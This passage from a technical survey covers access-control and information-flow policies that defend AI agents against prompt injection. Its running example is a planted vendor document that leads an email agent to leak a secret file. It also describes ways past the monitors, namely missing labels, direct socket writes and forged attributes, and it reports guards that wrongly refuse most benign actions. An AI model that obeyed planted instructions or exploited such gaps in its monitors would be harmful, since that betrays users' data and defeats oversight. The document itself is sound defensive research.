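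Issuers are now shortening the life of certificates instead. Let's Encrypt, the largest, announced in December 2025 that it would cut certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45. APNIC doubts that this will do much, because attackers now need only minutes to exploit a stolen key. Expiry works as revocation only if it comes before the damage is done, and an agent can do the damage with its next tool call.

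### A "session clean" statement for the email agent

The same method can replace Rule B in the running example. Suppose a trusted monitor, separate from the language model, sees every tool result before the model does. After each step it signs a statement that, at this step of this session, the context did not hold both untrusted and secret material. If the context does hold both, the monitor signs nothing. A single rule now takes the place of Rules A and B:

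- Rule D permits sending at step n if role=employee and the request contains a clean statement from step n − d or later.

The table follows one session, with the enforcement point refusing any request that Rule D does not permit.

| Step | What the agent has just read | Statement from the monitor | Email if d = 0 | Email if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the user's instructions | clean at step 1 | sent | sent |
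| 2 | the vendor's document | clean at step 2 | sent | sent |
| 3 | the secret file | none | refused | sent |
| 4 | a staff directory | none | refused | refused |

Rule D is monotonic at any given step. It contains only granting attributes, so the agent gains nothing by leaving one out. The permission ends because the step number changes and the statement becomes too old, which the definition of monotonicity allows. But with d = 1, the agent has one step in which it can send the secret file to a stranger. Only d = 0 is safe for this policy, and the monitor then has to issue a new statement for every email.

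The non-monotonic step has moved to the monitor. The monitor signs unless the log contains both kinds of material, which is Rule B as a negated condition. As the log grows, the monitor may stop signing but will never start again. It also depends on complete information. If the file tool fails to label the secret file, the monitor signs a false statement and the email goes out, as it would have under Rule B.

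The company is safer if a message between the monitor and the decision point is lost, because the agent then loses a permission, whereas a lost warning under Rule B would let it keep one. This matters most when the agent takes its attributes to another organisation, whose decision point has no access to the log. It matters much less in a system like AgentGuard, where the server that makes the decisions already holds the session history.

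### AC4A, an allow-only design for agents

Some designers of agent systems avoid deny rules altogether. In the *AC4A* framework (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), an agent can do only what someone has explicitly granted. Each grant pairs a resource with an action, such as reading a calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, the application reports which permissions the call needs, and AC4A subtracts what each grant covers, one grant at a time. The call goes ahead if nothing remains. Otherwise AC4A refuses it and shows the uncovered part to the user, who can decide whether to grant it.

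In a demonstration with Outlook's calendar, an agent with permission to read June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. In a second task, the agent could search for flights but needed a new grant to book one and another to read the user's credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden calls deliberately, so the demonstrations show that enforcement works but do not measure how well the system resists an attacker.

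An extra grant can cause AC4A to refuse a call, depending on how the application subtracts grants from what the call needs. AC4A lets applications use approximate methods, provided that they never overstate what a grant covers. Suppose a call needs tags 1, 2 and 3, the user has granted all three together, and the application's method can subtract a grant only if it equals the remaining need or is part of it. The call succeeds. If the user then adds a separate grant for tag 1 and AC4A processes it first, only tags 2 and 3 remain. The method can no longer subtract the larger grant, so AC4A refuses the call.

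Sharma and Grossman tell application developers to ensure that the order of grants does not affect the result. If developers do this, AC4A is monotonic in its grants, because it could process the old grants first, and if those already cover a call, a new grant cannot change the outcome.

Browser agents bring back the need for complete information. AC4A hides the protected parts of a web page, but an element that matches no entry in the page's configuration file needs no permission, so the agent can see any element that someone forgot to list.

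In AC4A, a grant lasts until the user removes it, and removing it may have no effect if another grant overlaps with it. For example, if a user revokes access to October 2026 but the agent also has access to the whole year, the agent can still access October. Sharma and Grossman warn that an agent with permission to change one event could later use that permission to delete another event on the same date. They suggest grants that expire after one use, but AC4A does not have them.

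AC4A's decisions do not depend on what the agent has read, and Sharma and Grossman state that access control of this kind cannot by itself stop prompt injection. If the employee in the running example had granted access to the vendor's document, the secret file and the email tool, the agent could read both documents and then email the secret file to the attacker.

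## The case for non-monotonic policies: some permissions must be withdrawn

AC4A's grants let the agent email the secret file because no rule connects the permission to send with what the agent has read. A non-monotonic policy can include such a rule. Supporters of these policies argue that some permissions, not only those that could leak data, are justified only until a certain fact arrives, and that the decision point should then withdraw them.

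| Purpose | Permitted at first | Fact that should end the permission |
|---|---|---|
| conflict of interest | an employee of company A opens its confidential file | she also works for a competitor |
| exception | an agent cancels a customer's booking | one of the flights has already departed |
| spending limit | an agent pays an invoice | it has already spent today's budget |
| preventing leaks | an agent emails an outsider | it has read a secret file |
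| emergency stop | an agent calls any tool | the security team has declared an incident |

In every row, one more fact should turn a permit into a denial. A monotonic policy can achieve this only with outside help, such as the monitor that signs clean statements. For an emergency stop, the monitor would have to keep sending every decision point a statement that there is still no incident. With a deny rule, the security team sends a single message when something goes wrong. This takes fewer messages but brings back the risk of a lost warning.

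### ABAC_C, a language for every policy

ABAC_C, the complete model that Crampton and Morisset offer beside their monotonic one, uses the same basic tests but only three operators: "not", "or", and an operator that turns ⊥ into deny and leaves permit and deny unchanged. Call the last one d. Since "and" can be built from "not" and "or", Rules A and B become:

d(role=employee) and not d(source=untrusted and data=secret)

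When the request contains only role=employee, the bracketed test on the right is ⊥. The operator d turns ⊥ into deny, "not" turns deny into permit, and the email goes out. The combination "not d" is implicit negation. When the context contains both untrusted and secret material, the same test is true and the policy denies the email.

The proof that ABAC_C can express every policy is a recipe for writing one:

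1. List all possible requests, placing each one after the smaller requests it contains.
2. For each request in the list, write a test that requires all its attributes.
3. When a real request arrives, find the last test in the list that succeeds. It belongs to exactly that request, because any other request whose attributes are all present is smaller and comes earlier.
4. Return whatever decision the author has chosen for that request.

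In the monotonic model, the choices in step 4 must respect the information ordering. ABAC_C has no such restriction, because its operators and constants can build any function on the three values. The attribute list must still be finite, because with infinitely many attributes there would be more policies than texts to write them in.

The proof also assumes that ⊥ is available as a constant, although the definition of ABAC_C does not include it. When every attribute has a value, the basic tests return only true or false, and none of the three operators can turn these into ⊥. Without the constant, no ABAC_C policy could return "not applicable" for such a request.

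In exchange, ABAC_C gives up ABAC_M's guarantee against attribute hiding, so someone has to check each policy separately. Crampton and Morisset point out that every non-monotonic language has this weakness.

### FORGE and the vendor's document

Palumbo and colleagues enforce the original version of Rule B with a system called FORGE, which records a session as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that may depend on it. When the language model writes a message, FORGE draws an edge to it from every message in the history the model received, since any of them may have influenced it.

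Before a tool call runs, a monitor outside the model pauses it. The monitor collects every event upstream of the call, along with its arguments and the user's verified identity, and passes these facts to a Datalog engine. The main rule in the example is:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Two more rules define an event as Tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. HasSecret works the same way for sensitive data. These definitions are recursive, so a label follows the data through any number of intermediate steps.

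If the engine derives Deny for a call, FORGE blocks it. If it derives Allow and no Deny, the call goes ahead. If it derives neither, FORGE applies a default decision that the company has chosen in advance. Suppose the agent tries to email an outsider at different points in the session:

| What the agent has read | Labels that reach the email | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the user's request | none | default decision |
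| the request and the vendor's document | tainted | default decision |
| the request, the document and the secret file | tainted, secret | deny |

This policy has no Allow rule, so it must allow by default for any email to go out. A company that prefers to deny by default can add Rule A as an Allow rule. The last row stays the same because FORGE uses deny-overrides, meaning that one matching deny rule outweighs every allow rule. Amazon's Cedar, a policy language in commercial use, resolves conflicts between its "forbid" and "permit" rules the same way.

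Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, using planted text disguised as a compulsory compliance audit. When the only defense was a prompt telling the agent not to leak data, it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule in force, none of the five attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed, every time, the harmless task of emailing a colleague a summary of an internal report.

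### Negation in layers

FORGE's rules may also contain "not". One example rule denies a protected call if the agent has no approval for it. Negation can make a set of rules ambiguous. With the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", either p or q could be true, and the rules don't determine which.

Stratified negation rules out such circles. It requires that the predicates fit into layers so that each rule negates only predicates from lower layers. The engine starts at the bottom and completes each layer before it starts the next. In the approval example, it first derives every approval that the facts support, then tests whether one is missing. Every set of facts therefore leads to exactly one result, and the evaluation always finishes.

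The method makes negation unambiguous but not monotonic. A fact that arrives later can still change the result of the next evaluation.

Deny rules can also correct a permission that is too easy to obtain. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the largest file in a folder. The user has not named the file, so FORGE uses the tool's listing to identify the largest one and allows the agent to delete only that file. But if the agent lists the folder again after the deletion, a different file is now the largest, and the same rule would let the agent delete it too. An attacker could also arrange for a search to return only one file, which would then count as the largest.

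Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that denies the deletion if any listing in the context points to a different file. The first listing still points to the deleted file, so the agent cannot then delete another. But an attacker who gets a misleading listing into the context can also block the deletion the user asked for.

### What FORGE achieved on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a prompt injection benchmark that gives agents tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and plants instructions in the output of their tools. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent through the benchmark five times in each configuration. Each pass had 97 tasks without an attack and 949 attacked runs.

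The comparison covers two policies, both enforced by FORGE. The information-flow policy, taken from an earlier defence called FIDES, blocks every consequential call once the context contains untrusted content. It also blocks the release of confidential data to recipients without clearance. The provenance policy checks where each argument came from. For instance, a tainted email can still be sent if the recipient's address appears in the user's own request or in a trusted record. The user must also have asked for the kind of action involved, such as a deletion.

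In a third defence, the tool filter, a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use for the whole task, so the filter does not revoke anything. The figures below are for runs in which the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that took effect |
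|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's calls, while the final column excludes cases in which FORGE blocked all of those calls. In every attack that still took effect under the two policies, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its written answer. FORGE could not block this because it involves no tool call.

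Both policies withdraw permissions, but agents completed almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy. The number of tasks lost to revocation thus depends largely on how much a policy revokes at once. Even so, a blocked call usually meant a failed task. Without an attack, agents finished only 36 of the 151 runs in which FORGE had refused a call under the provenance policy, and 10 of 287 under the information-flow policy.

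The tool filter is the harder alternative for this position to beat. Agents using it completed about 11 percentage points more of the unattacked tasks than those under the provenance policy, and it needs no record of what the agent has read. A company should choose the provenance policy only if it values the drop from 3.1% to 0.2% more than those tasks, as it probably would for an agent that can move money. The figures come from a 2024 model and one of the benchmark's standard attacks, so they don't show how well either defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

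Revocation did better when the rules were part of the task. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, Palumbo and colleagues enforced the rules of an airline and a shop. The airline's policy forbids cancelling a booking after a flight departs, and the shop's policy locks an order after the agent changes its items. The agents already had these rules in their prompts, but with enforcement their average success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop.

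### Permissions that end when the agent uses them

Unlike a ban on leaks, a spending limit is a permission that the agent uses up. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such cases. In its main example, an agent must extract the public fields from a private report, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. Both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application must allow the send, and each has its own count. Agenra reduces both counts before the mail tool runs and does not restore them if the tool fails, because the message may have gone out anyway. A planted instruction to try again therefore cannot trigger a second send.

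One can write such a limit as a negated condition, which permits the send if the log contains no earlier attempt, or as a token that the agent hands in. The token is a granting attribute, and the permission ends because the attribute disappears, which a monotonic policy allows. Agenra's approvals work like tokens. A reviewer approves one exact call, and Agenra uses up the approval before the call runs. If the agent edits the summary after the reviewer has seen it, the approval no longer applies. The approval also doesn't cover an identical summary that the agent produces again, because Agenra gives every new result its own identity.

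Usage limits can also make a policy non-monotonic in its rules, so that a more generous policy permits less. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task where an agent may delete file B once and file A once. Agenra searches the permissions in order and uses the first one that fits.

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| one deletion of B; one deletion of A | both succeed | second refused |
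| one deletion of A or B; one deletion of A | second refused | both succeed |

Widening the first permission breaks the legitimate sequence, because deleting A now uses up the permission that B needs. It also allows the agent to delete A twice, which the task forbids.

To catch such errors, Agenra checks whether every call that succeeds under the old permissions has a matching success under the new ones, and whether the remaining counts still correspond. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test this. The checks approved all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that did not. Passing the checks does not establish that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on sends keeps every old workflow but also allows a second approved email to Alice.

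### PTaCL's reply to the hiding objection

The objection to all these policies is that someone can gain access by hiding a fact from the decision point. One reply is to design the decision point to account for facts that may be missing. In *PTaCL*, a policy returns the set of decisions that are still possible, and the system permits a request only if that set is exactly {permit}.

Suppose the request contains only role=employee. Rule A returns {permit}. The decision point cannot determine whether Rule B applies, because the request contains no information about sources or secrecy, so it considers both possibilities. Rule B returns deny if it applies and ⊥ if it does not. Combining each result with Rule A's under XACML's deny-overrides gives {permit, deny}, and the system refuses the email.

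*PTaCL* proves that hiding attributes can then only add decisions to the set, provided that the policy's tests do not turn ⊥ into false. So a requester who could not get {permit} with the full request cannot get it with part of that request. Unlike the theorem about operators described earlier, this result covers XACML's deny-overrides, but it assumes that the decision point receives either all values of an attribute or none.

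A lost source label breaks that assumption. Suppose the agent has read a secret file, an internal page and a stranger's email, but the email's label is missing. The request contains source=internal and data=secret, so the set is {permit} and the agent's message goes out.

### Certifying that hiding does not help

The opposite approach is to examine a policy before anyone uses it. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, call a policy resistant if a permitted request always stays permitted when attributes are added to it. Their tool, ATRAP, searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, tries to construct a proof of resistance that the proof assistant Isabelle can check.

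One policy used to test ATRAP denies Austrians and permits everyone else. ATRAP finds that a person with another nationality gets access but loses it when she adds that she is also Austrian. It proves that this cannot happen under a policy that permits the French and denies everyone else.

Testing every request is infeasible even for a single attribute, because a person could in principle hold any combination of 193 nationalities, which makes 2¹⁹³ requests. ATRAP merges all the values that the policy does not mention into one, since the policy treats them alike. This leaves only four different requests for the Austrian policy. ATRAP also compares each request only with those that lack exactly one of its attributes, because if hiding several attributes helps, removing them one at a time must change the decision at some step.

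The search time still grows exponentially with the number of attribute values in the policy. The search for a proof is usually faster, but it fails more often as policies grow. ATRAP proved resistance for all 957 resistant policies in the group with the simplest structure, but for only 503 of 861 in the most complex group for which Griesmayer and Morisset give a figure. These policies were all random, so the success rate on policies that companies use could be quite different.

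ATRAP cannot certify Rule B. If any result other than {permit} counts as a refusal, resistance is the same as monotonicity under the grant ordering, so a policy that withdraws permissions on new information fails by definition. Supporters of non-monotonic policies can still use ATRAP to sort their rules. If it certifies the rules for reading files but finds a counterexample in the rules for email, the company knows that a missing label would be dangerous for email.

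### Trying out the missing attributes

Extended evaluation avoids the all-or-nothing assumption by asking what would happen if the missing attributes were added. Crampton and others proposed it in 2015, and Morisset, Willemse and Zannone (2019), in *A framework for the extended evaluation of ABAC policies*, found a faster way to compute it. If P(q) is the policy's ordinary decision on request q, the extended evaluation is

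E(q) = {P(q′) : q ⊆ q′ and q′ is possible}

The phrase "is possible" allows for constraints on which attributes can occur together. Their example is a system that admits Belgians but not the Dutch. A request that lists only Belgian nationality gives {permit, deny}, because the person might also be Dutch. If a constraint limits everyone to three nationalities, someone who lists Belgian, British and French gets {permit}, because they cannot also be Dutch.

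The next table compares the two methods on the running example. Each request also contains role=employee. The constraint allows a request to have several sources but at most one value for data, which is the most secret level in the context so far.

| Other attributes | PTaCL's set | Extended evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| none | permit, deny | permit, deny |
| data=public | permit, deny | permit |
| source=internal, data=secret | permit | permit, deny |
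| source=untrusted, data=secret | deny | deny |

In the second row PTaCL's set is too cautious because its "and" returns ⊥ whenever either part is ⊥, even though public data can never trigger Rule B, whatever the source. In the third row the email label is missing, and extended evaluation detects the danger.

The computational difficulty is the number of possible requests. With 206 nationalities and no constraints, one request has 2²⁰⁵ possible completions. Morisset and colleagues avoid listing them by compiling the policy and its constraints into binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions. They tested the method on three real policies, including one for a conference management system. Compilation took a few seconds, whereas a simple search would have had to cover millions of requests. After compilation, the time to evaluate a request grows at most in proportion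 to the number of attribute values.

The method needs a finite list of values for every attribute, and someone has to supply correct constraints. If the constraints allow at most three nationalities but a person can have four, an applicant who lists three and hides a Dutch passport gets in.

Suppose the system permits a request only if E(q) is exactly {permit}. If r contains everything in q and more, every possible completion of r is also a completion of q. E(r) is then a subset of E(q), so if E(q) is {permit}, E(r) is too. The system is therefore monotonic under the grant ordering. This stops attribute hiding but removes the flexibility that made non-monotonic policies attractive for agents. In the running example without the constraint on data, the agent could not send even its first email, because it might turn out to have read both kinds of material.

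The solution is to distinguish missing facts from facts that are not yet true. Suppose a trusted log lists every tool result so far, but some results lack labels. The possible requests should include those in which an unlabelled result is secret, but not those in which the agent opens a secret file an hour from now. The agent can then send its first email, and the permission ends when a new log entry changes which requests are possible. Extended evaluation can thus make up for missing labels, but only if the log is complete.

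### Recording every restricting fact

FORGE's guarantee depends on the same kind of record. Palumbo and colleagues promise that no action the policy denies will run, provided the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the facts it supplies faithfully describe what happened. Because Datalog treats an unrecorded fact as false, a secret file that nobody has classified as sensitive triggers no denial. Denying by default does not help when an Allow rule such as Rule A applies.

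FORGE is designed to delay each decision until the engine has received all the events on which the action depends. But code that writes directly to a network socket bypasses the monitor. And if a tool internally starts several tasks that send messages at the same time, the engine may decide before all of their events are in the graph.

By the sign rule, an extra edge in the graph can be restricting in one policy and granting in another. Palumbo and colleagues call extra edges conservative because they can only lead to more blocking. That is true of the rule against leaks, where an edge can carry a taint label to an email. But another of their policies lets an agent query a drug database if its request depends on an earlier approval, so a mistaken edge from somebody else's approval could grant access.

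Labels are easier to make safe than edges. The company can write a rule that treats every tool result as sensitive unless a trusted list marks it as public, and a similar rule that treats every source as untrusted by default. Stratified negation permits such rules. If someone forgets to classify a file, the agent then loses a permission instead of leaking the file. The monitor must still record every tool result and what depends on it, because the rules cannot apply to a result that is not in the graph.

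## The case for letting untrusted context only remove permissions

If a rule treats every unlisted source as untrusted, an agent that reads a stranger's text ends up with the same permissions or fewer. Some designers want the whole policy to work this way, so that untrusted material can remove permissions but never add them. In their view, untrusted context can revoke a permission, and revocation is the purpose of the policy.

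An attacker who controls the text of a vendor's document would use any wording that could add a permission. If reading the document can only remove permissions, the most the attacker can do by changing them is stop the agent from finishing its work. Supporters accept this nuisance to prevent leaks.

Let T be the attributes that come from trusted sources and U those that enter a request because the agent has read untrusted material. The position requires that, for every T,

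U ⊆ U′ implies P(T ∪ U′) ≤ P(T ∪ U)

under the grant ordering. This reverses monotonicity for U alone. A trusted fact, such as a manager's approval, may still add a permission.

Letting untrusted context only remove permissions also changes which attacks work. Under a monotonic policy, an attacker may gain a permission by forging an attribute, but not by hiding one. Under this rule, planting more untrusted text gains the attacker no permission, but if the record of that text disappears, the agent may keep a permission it should have lost.

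### The arithmetic of labels

One way to build such a policy is to label the whole session, as Kravchenko and colleagues do in APPA. Each read intersects the sets of permitted readers and keeps the lower of the two trust levels.

Suppose Nora is the employee in the running example, Omar is her colleague and Vera is the vendor's contact. All three may read the vendor's document, but only Nora and Omar may read the secret file. The two reads change the session's label as follows:

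({Nora, Omar, Vera}, trusted) combined with ({Nora, Omar, Vera}, untrusted) gives ({Nora, Omar, Vera}, untrusted)

({Nora, Omar, Vera}, untrusted) combined with ({Nora, Omar}, trusted) gives ({Nora, Omar}, untrusted)

A system needs rules for deciding, based on the label, which calls to allow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two. "Trusted action" permits a call only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. "Permitted flow" permits sending data only if every recipient may read it. A tool with serious consequences, such as one that changes a supplier's bank details, must satisfy trusted action. A tool that sends data out has to satisfy only one of the two.

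| What the agent has just read | Session label | Email Vera | Email Omar | Change bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's request | Nora, Omar, Vera; trusted | permit | permit | permit |
| the vendor's document | Nora, Omar, Vera; untrusted | permit | permit | deny |
| the secret file | Nora, Omar; untrusted | deny | permit | deny |
| Nora's payslip | Nora; untrusted | deny | deny | deny |

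After the last read, the agent can email only Nora. The email rule works like Rule B but also depends on the recipient, so the agent can still send Nora her summary, which Rule B would block.

If the agent reads the secret file before the vendor's document, it can still email Vera in between, because the context is still trusted and the system assumes that Nora intended the disclosure. Once the agent has read both, the label is the same whichever it read first. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the final label depends only on the starting label and the set of things read, so an attacker cannot improve it by changing the order. They also prove that a label can fall only a limited number of times. With three readers and two trust levels, the limit is four.

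Shrinking a label is guaranteed to only remove permissions if every rule requires more readers or more trust. A rule that permits a tool only in untrusted contexts would instead grant a permission when trust falls. For rules of the usual kind, Kravchenko and colleagues show that an agent cannot unblock a refused call by reading more data, so APPA also includes ways to recover after a block.

Intersecting the sets of permitted readers also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has also written. After the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send Marco the figures without asking. It cannot reply to Priya either, although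 she supplied the figures.

### From information-flow control to FIDES

These labels come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that labels data and propagates the labels as programs process it. Kolluri and colleagues trace the idea to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work. In her model, data derived from several inputs gets a label at least as restrictive as the label on each input.

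*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an early application of the technique to AI agents, developed at Microsoft. Tools return labelled results, and the program around the language model combines these labels into a label for the context. Any call the model proposes inherits the context's label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the model. A policy engine checks the call before the tool runs.

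Costa and colleagues first added this tracking to a basic agent and found that one untrusted read could block most of the remaining task. FIDES reduces this problem by storing a tool result in a variable if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. Only the variable's name goes into the context. The model can pass the variable to another tool or to a second, isolated language model that has no tools.

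In the running example, the isolated model would summarise the vendor's document and FIDES would store the summary in another variable. The main model would then call the email tool with Nora's chosen recipient and that variable as the message. A planted instruction could spoil the summary but not change the recipient, because the main model never reads that instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested both designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

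| Type of task | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent, but none succeeded against either design with rules, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The travel tasks were an exception because the rules let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so the basic agent did no worse with the rules, while GPT-4o often handled FIDES's variables badly. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

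When a task requires the agent to act on what a document contains, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer in a trusted decision. This relaxes the principle slightly, because an attacker can then influence a consequential call by one bit. Kolluri and colleagues add another exception, called endorsement, in which the user vouches for untrusted data before the agent opens it, so the context keeps its trusted label on the user's authority.

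FIDES controls direct flows of data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn a little about a secret if the agent's choices depend on it. Costa and colleagues judged a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would forbid nearly every publicly visible call after the agent had read something confidential.

### Simpler versions in products

Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The feature is still experimental. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub. When the agent reads a stranger's report, its context becomes untrusted and it loses the tool that writes files. If a planted instruction then makes it open a file of passwords, its context becomes private and it loses the tool that posts public comments.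 Microsoft acknowledges in the documentation that the context stays untrusted for the rest of the run unless someone explicitly removes the report from it.

If a tool's output has no label, the framework treats it as untrusted and public. This default fails closed for trust but not for confidentiality, although Microsoft describes it as failing closed. If a developer forgets to label the output of a tool that reads password files, the framework treats the passwords as public and lets the agent post them.

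Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent should have at most two of three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. Applying the rule requires no label arithmetic. Rule B is an instance of it because it removes the agent's ability to send once the agent has used the other two.

### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

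A still blunter policy removes a fixed set of tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls this a fence. If C is the set of tools the agent holds and F the set to revoke, an untrusted read changes C to

C without F

Dongol proves that, with a fence in place, an injection cannot cause leaks beyond those the agent's planned task already allows. The proof compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same fence but never obeys untrusted text. Anything an attacker can learn from the real agent, they could also learn from the imaginary one with suitable input.

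The theorem requires F to contain every tool an injection could call, and no later input may restore access to those tools. It also assumes that a trusted planner fixes the task's steps before the agent reads untrusted text, that each injection causes a single call, and that when the model follows an injection does not depend on any secret. The attacker must be unable to see refused calls or the timing of permitted ones.

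The fence has to take effect no later than the first untrusted read. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an untrusted email, loses the sending tool a moment later, and then reads a secret. The agent can still leak data before it loses the tool, because its memory may have held private data from the start. Rule B has the same weakness. If the agent remembers an account number from an earlier session and nobody has labelled it secret, the vendor's document can make the agent email that number while Rule B still permits sending.

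Returning the tools too early also causes leaks. If the user's next message restores the sending tool while the old email is still in the context, the model may obey the old instruction. Dongol's solution is to restore tools only in a fresh session with an empty context.

An agent cannot reply to an email after reading it if the fence covers the sending tool. This loss does not violate Dongol's definition of security, because the imaginary agent loses the same tool. A monitor that refused every call would also satisfy the definition, so designers have to measure separately how much useful work the agent can still do.

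### FAVA's permission graph

Labels on a whole session say nothing about how data reached a particular call. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, describe a system that records these paths, much as FORGE's taint rules do, and gives the checking to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. FAVA works in four stages:

1. A language model reads the task and any accompanying rules. It fills in a structured form with the intent, the assets to protect, the actions, the conditions to meet first and the destinations of data, and links each entry to its evidence.
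2. Ordinary code turns the form into a permission graph. The nodes include data sources, tool calls and destinations, and the edges show what each node depends on.
3. Before any action with outside effects, the solver checks the graph against the policy.
4. A gateway runs or blocks the action. New events add nodes, edges and labels to the graph, and the solver checks the next action on the larger graph.

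Let H[v, ℓ] mean that label ℓ has reached node v, and let A[v, c] mean that the node has capability c, such as permission to send. In this notation, Rule B becomes

not (H[email, untrusted] and H[email, secret] and A[email, send])

The email call needs the capability to send, so the solver must treat A[email, send] as true. This causes no conflict while the agent has read only the vendor's document. Once the secret file also feeds into the email, all three parts are true and the constraint fails. FAVA then blocks the call and reports the path the labels took to reach it.

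Zhang and colleagues claim that if the solver refuses an action on one graph, it also refuses that action on any graph that adds only taint. Extra nodes and edges can add labels to the email but cannot remove any, and sending the email still requires the capability to send. Any constraint that failed on the original graph therefore also fails on the larger one. New taint can still block an action that was previously permitted.

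### What the claim excludes

The claim does not apply if the new graph adds any of the following:

- a trusted sanitizer, such as a tool that removes secret parts from a text according to a fixed specification
- a declassification, which explicitly allows the release of protected data
- a positive fact that satisfies a condition, such as tests_passed

The last exclusion matters for a rule that lets a coding agent commit changes only after the tests have passed:

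A[v, commit] implies Seen(tests_passed, v)

FAVA blocks the commit until an earlier node records that the tests passed, and may then permit it. Because the tests_passed attribute can grant permissions and taint labels restrict them, FAVA as a whole is not monotonic in either direction.

Zhang and colleagues examined instruction files for coding agents in public software projects and found that 90% of the projects had rules about the order of steps, such as not committing before running the tests. A policy that can only remove permissions cannot express this example, because the agent has to gain permission to commit during the session. Such policies therefore exclude much of what developers want from a policy.

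They also determine whether untrusted context can widen permissions. The principle holds if the test result comes from a trusted program, but if a planted file can make FAVA record tests_passed, the attacker has gained a permission. FAVA guards against one version of this by requiring an explicit specification for each sanitizer, so a language model cannot clear a secret label just by calling its output a summary.

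The argument also covers only refusals by the solver. The gateway blocks some actions in which the solver finds no violation, because the language model has marked the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. The proof does not guarantee that the model would mark the same task the same way again.

### How the 90.5% score hides refusals

Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases. In each, it had to allow or block an action, and the score is the share of correct decisions:

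score = (harmful actions blocked + benign actions allowed) / all cases

FAVA scored 90.5%, but 638 of the 801 cases called for a block, so the score is weak evidence of how it handles benign actions. The last column of the table shows the score for a guard that blocks everything.

| Dataset | Harmful actions blocked | Benign actions allowed | FAVA's score | Score for blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
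| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| all | 631 of 638 | 94 of 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

Blocking everything would beat FAVA on OctoBench, which tests coding agents, and tie with it on OpenAgentSafety, a broader set of agent tasks. A keyword filter in the same comparison blocked every OpenAgentSafety case and scored 84.4%, the same as FAVA.

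Zhang and colleagues report that FAVA allowed 57.7% of benign actions overall, and they describe FAVA as deliberately conservative. But 91 of the 94 allowed actions came from the two ActPlane datasets, so the average hides how restrictive FAVA was on the other two, where it allowed 3 of 72 benign actions.

For the recorded traces, the benchmark supplied evidence about each case, and FAVA attached it directly to the nodes that broke a rule. The perfect score on those traces shows that the solver works when it receives good labels. In the other datasets, the language model had to extract the labels from ordinary text, and it often marked harmless material as dangerous. In one case, an agent was writing an apology that quoted an offensive remark supplied by the user, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse. Such errors are worse because refusals provably persist, so further taint cannot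 correct a mistaken label.

### Kairos and context that can add permissions

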